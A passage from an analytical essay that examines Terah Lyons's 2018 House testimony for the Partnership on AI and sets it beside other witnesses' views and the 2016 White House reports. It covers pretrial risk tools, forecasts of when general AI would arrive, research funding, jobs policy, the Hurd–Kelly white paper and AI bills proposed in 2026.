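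PAI's members could not agree on whether a much better tool could ever justify detaining someone without a hearing. Some objected on principle, because a score showing that a defendant resembles people who reoffended does not establish that jail is the only way to get that defendant to court. Peter Eckersley, who worked on the report at PAI, writes on his homepage that the group agreed on the requirements for such systems but not on whether courts should ever use them. Hurd therefore got only a partial answer, a year late, which was that courts should not use these tools yet and perhaps never should.

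Some supporters of the tools accepted this. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had helped to develop pretrial risk assessments, agreed with PAI's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). But it defended well-tested tools as an alternative to bail schedules, which set a fixed bail amount for each charge. This is a serious argument, because rejecting the software does not make the existing system fair. California's voters rejected S.B. 10 in a 2020 referendum, which left cash bail in place.

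PAI did not fully meet the standard Lyons set at the hearing. The report's introduction credits member organisations and experts in algorithmic fairness and criminal justice. It does not mention defendants or their families, although some of PAI's civil society members could partly speak for them.

### When general AI would arrive

Hurd asked Lyons what the next technical milestone in AI would be. She named systems that could handle "more generalized tasks than just the very narrow AI" then in use. When he asked whether that would take nine months, a decade or 20 years, she said it was "years and years away" and "probably decades". This was her personal estimate, since PAI had none.

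She was wrong about the milestone as she had worded it. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a single language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple computer code from a written instruction and a few examples. By 2023 millions of people were using general-purpose models for tasks that nobody had specifically built them to do. The milestone therefore came two to five years after her testimony, depending on how strictly one reads her words.

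Lyons may have meant something more demanding by "general AI". She called the milestone a "moonshot", and in 2018 many researchers used the term to mean a machine that matched people at nearly everything. An even stricter definition would require a system to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

"Decades" could still prove a good estimate by standards this strict. But Lyons did not mention such standards, and a member of Congress listening to her would reasonably have concluded that software that could do many different tasks was a problem for a later generation.

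Lyons qualified her estimate when Hurd asked what was holding the technology back. She said she was "pretty far away from the technical research" and was not the best person on the panel to answer. Hurd did not ask Clark, whose laboratory published its first GPT model two months later.

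## Federal strategy, research funding and jobs

For his final question, Hurd gave each witness 30 seconds to say what they wanted from the subcommittee and from Congress, and Lyons asked for more conversation.

### What the witnesses wanted from Congress

According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, Lyons wanted more such hearings and more "knowledge transfer" between people who work on technology and those who govern it. She offered PAI's help with that. She also wanted policymakers to consider the "unique impact and role" they might have in governing technology, especially in a multistakeholder setting.

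Congress could have met the first request by holding another hearing. The second is closer to a strategy, but Lyons did not say what role lawmakers should play. She could have meant that they should join discussions like those at the Partnership on AI, or write the rules after everyone had spoken.

Buchanan asked for little more, praising the hearings and urging committees to spend time on subjects that are important but not yet urgent. Clark and Shapiro made more specific requests.

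In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) urged government to measure AI to make better policy. He complained that companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret, that researchers had no standard environments for testing robots, and that there was little information about where governments and businesses were using AI. He suggested putting one agency in charge of measurement, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced more than 700 reports before it closed in 1995.

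He also wanted agencies to hold competitions, as DARPA had done for self-driving cars. Hurd applied the idea to Medicare overpayments and asked how to choose a winner from 50 teams. Clark warned that in AI you get whatever you optimise for, then suggested scoring the teams on how quickly people moved through the system. Software that immediately approved every claim would win that contest and make the overpayments worse. Clark was thinking aloud, though, and he also advised Hurd to analyse any goal before setting it.

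In *Testimony of Gary Shapiro*, Shapiro wrote that America did not need "a high-profile top-down initiative" to lead in AI. He credited its past success to private companies, supported by government research and light regulation. But at the hearing he wanted big national goals, such as halving road deaths by a set date. He suggested that Congress could adopt one as a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without the force of law. These positions are consistent if government chooses the goal and companies work out how to reach it, which is how he described the switch to high-definition television.

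Hurd also asked Shapiro who in government should direct investment in AI. Shapiro talked about goals and then, at length, about privacy, but did not name anyone. Hurd did not ask Lyons the same question, despite her White House experience.

### Research money and the 2016 White House reports

Lyons did not ask for federal research money in her written statement or her answers. She came closest when Kelly asked how well AI could prevent crime online, and she replied that the solution would include policy and "further research in certain areas related to security". She did not say who should pay for it. In her written statement, she committed PAI to the "financial support of objective third-party studies" on subjects such as safety and fairness.

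The White House had taken a clearer position while she worked there. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The subcommittee that developed it had Lyons as its executive secretary. The report made 23 policy recommendations, according to Wright and Hager's *White House OSTP Report* (2016). One was that the federal government should prioritize basic and long-term AI research, and a companion document set out a plan for that research. According to Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016), the government spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015 and expected to spend $1.2 billion the next year. Experts and members of the public who advised the White House also suggested adapting existing regulations to cover AI.

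A second report, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed in December. It set out three broad strategies: develop AI for its benefits, train people for new kinds of work, and support workers who lose out. Jonathan Dworin, who summarised it for the nonprofit SSTI, reported that many of the business leaders, technologists and economists whom OSTP consulted wanted more government investment in AI. He also reported the conclusion that there was a strong case for more research funding. Lyons must have known the argument well, but she did not use it at the hearing or mention either report. Shapiro did bring up the 2016 reports, writing that China's plan for AI leadership "in many ways mirrors" their recommendations.

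Two days before Lyons testified, the accounting firm EY (2018) released a podcast interview in which she discussed data privacy and the government's role in developing leading technology. EY's summary mentions her view that Obama took a personal interest in AI, but it doesn't mention any request for research money.

Asking Congress for research money would probably not have divided PAI, since witnesses from four of its partners called for more research funding during the series of hearings. Lyons's silence on the subject therefore seems to reflect her view of PAI's purpose more than any disagreement among its members.

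### Jobs

Lyons wrote that AI could "inject great value into the economy" but also cause disruption, as new kinds of work appeared and automation made others less necessary. She hoped for a wave of new businesses like the one that followed the smartphone. She mentioned a growing discussion about how to limit the disruption and share the gains, but did not recommend a policy or estimate how many jobs were at risk.

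The other witnesses cited many estimates, which disagreed even on whether AI would increase or reduce the total number of jobs. The World Economic Forum, cited by Clark, forecast that AI would destroy about 7 million jobs worldwide by 2020 and create 2 million, a net loss of 5 million. The research firm Gartner forecast that it would destroy 1.8 million and create 2.3 million, a net gain of half a million. Buchanan, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Ben Buchanan*, worried that change would come too fast for anyone to respond. He cited research finding that new jobs had not replaced those lost to automation, although theory predicted they would.

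Kelly asked the panel two questions about workers, starting with whether companies struggled to protect data because too few people had the right skills. Buchanan said demand for such people was enormous in both AI and cybersecurity, and Lyons briefly agreed. Clark said the country needed 10 or 100 times more of them. According to his written statement, the University of California at Berkeley admitted 13 of 474 applicants for PhDs in AI in 2011, and 46 of 2,229 in 2018.

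Kelly also asked what investments the country should make for people likely to lose their jobs. She put the question to "whoever wants to answer", and Shapiro and Clark answered but Lyons did not. Shapiro wanted to copy retraining schemes that had already worked, offer people incentives to move to where the jobs were, and build up apprenticeships as Germany had. Clark said he had no good economic model of how many jobs would disappear if a new industrial robot arrived in a manufacturing region. He argued that without one, the government could not tell where retraining would do the most good.

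Nobody had asked Lyons by name, so it would be unfair to say she dodged the question. But she could at least have told Kelly what PAI's working group on the subject planned to study.

The Obama White House had given a much fuller answer in December 2016, when the Executive Office of the President wrote in a report that "aggressive policy action will be needed" to help Americans disadvantaged by these changes. According to TOP500's *White House Frames AI Policy*, the United States was spending 0.1% of its GDP on training and other labour market programmes, less than half of what it had spent 30 years earlier. The White House proposed a sixfold increase in funding for job training, to match Germany. Inside Privacy's *White House Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and the Economy* adds that the White House also wanted to invest in unemployment insurance and develop wage insurance, which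 replaces part of the pay that displaced workers lose when they have to take lower-paid jobs. OSTP staff contributed to the report, but that does not establish that Lyons worked on it.

In 2019, PAI's working group published case studies of how three companies had introduced AI: Axis Bank in India, Tata Steel in Europe and Zymergen, an American biotechnology firm. Such studies can show how managers make decisions about introducing AI and how particular jobs change, but they cannot supply the regional forecasts that Clark wanted. Three companies are also too few to show which kinds of help work best for people who lose their jobs.

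### The subcommittee's white paper

*Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) set out the subcommittee's conclusions that September. Hurd and Kelly mainly recommended that the federal government spend more on research and development. They also encouraged public agencies to work with employers, unions and educators on retraining, and wanted the federal government to invest more in AI skills for its own workforce. Unlike the Obama White House, they did not say how much more to spend on training.

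On bias, Hurd and Kelly recommended that agencies using AI to make consequential decisions about people ensure that the algorithms are "accountable and inspectable". They quoted Charles Isbell, the Georgia Tech dean who testified in February, in support. At the same hearing, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute had warned against requiring transparency by law because an opaque system may make better diagnoses, a point Buchanan also made in April. Hurd and Kelly avoided part of this problem by limiting their recommendation to public agencies, but a public hospital could still have to choose between accuracy and transparency.

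They recommended that the government first check whether existing rules already covered a risk, and change or add to those rules only where they fell short. They also wanted a widely accepted standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products to be in place before any new regulation.

Hurd and Kelly's white paper mentions PAI once, as one of two "civil society groups" researching and discussing bias, which is an odd description of an organisation that technology companies founded. Of the witnesses at the April hearing, the paper cites Buchanan and Shapiro by name but never cites Lyons. It also quotes a report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI helped to write.

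Some of the white paper's advice does resemble Lyons's. Hurd and Kelly encouraged governments to discuss bias with universities, nonprofits and companies, much as she had. But other witnesses had said similar things, including James Kurose of the National Science Foundation, who told the subcommittee in March that social scientists had to be involved as well as engineers. The white paper is closer to Clark's proposals. It suggests a role for NIST in setting standards, praises the AI Index (a project he helped to produce that tracks AI's progress) and calls for a national competition. Even these similarities do not prove that he persuaded anyone. John Everett of DARPA, for example, had already described the agency's self-driving car contest in March.

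Hurd and Kelly also wrote that witnesses at the hearings "universally supported" more funding for research and development. The House Oversight Committee transcript of the first hearing shows all four witnesses in favour. Etzioni, for example, said America should invest "much more than China".

It was less true of the second. When Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the officials whether they needed more money, Everett said only that DARPA supported the President's budget request, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. When pressed, Keith Nakasone of the General Services Administration agreed that more money would help his agency. Kurose came closest to arguing for more research money. His foundation was spending $122 million on core AI research, and he said it had turned down $174 million in other proposals that reviewers had rated competitive or highly competitive.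 Douglas Maughan of the Department of Homeland Security did not answer before Lynch's time ran out.

These officials could hardly have campaigned for an increase, because they worked for a president whose budget would, according to Kelly, cut research and development outside the Defense Department by 21.2%. Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican, asked whether any of them would turn down more money, and none said they would. His point was that everybody wants more money and Congress has to set priorities.

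At the third hearing, Clark and Buchanan clearly wanted more investment in research. Shapiro praised government research but did not ask for a larger budget, and Lyons did not raise the subject. Nothing she said conflicts with the recommendation, which Hurd and Kelly could accurately have called "widely supported", but they had no basis for counting her as a supporter.

They could also have chosen better figures. They noted that the United States spent $497 billion on research and development in 2015 and that China's spending had risen 200% since 2000, but those figures cover all research, by companies as well as governments. The federal government spent $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, about 0.2% of the American total. China could overtake the United States in total research spending without overtaking it in AI, or the reverse.

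### From the white paper to the bills of 2026

In their white paper, Hurd and Kelly urged the Senate to pass the OPEN Government Data Act, which makes non-sensitive federal data available to the public. Intel's witness had asked for the Act by name in February 2018. The President signed it in January 2019 as part of a larger bill, but the House had already passed it before the hearings began, so little of the credit for it belongs to the witnesses or the white paper.

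In September 2020 Hurd and Kelly introduced a resolution on the principles that should guide a national AI strategy, covering the workforce, national security, research and ethics. The House adopted it that December. The resolution expressed the opinion of the House and was not binding, much like the "sense of Congress" that Shapiro had suggested.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, going well beyond the white paper's advice to start with existing rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government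 evaluators inside AI companies.
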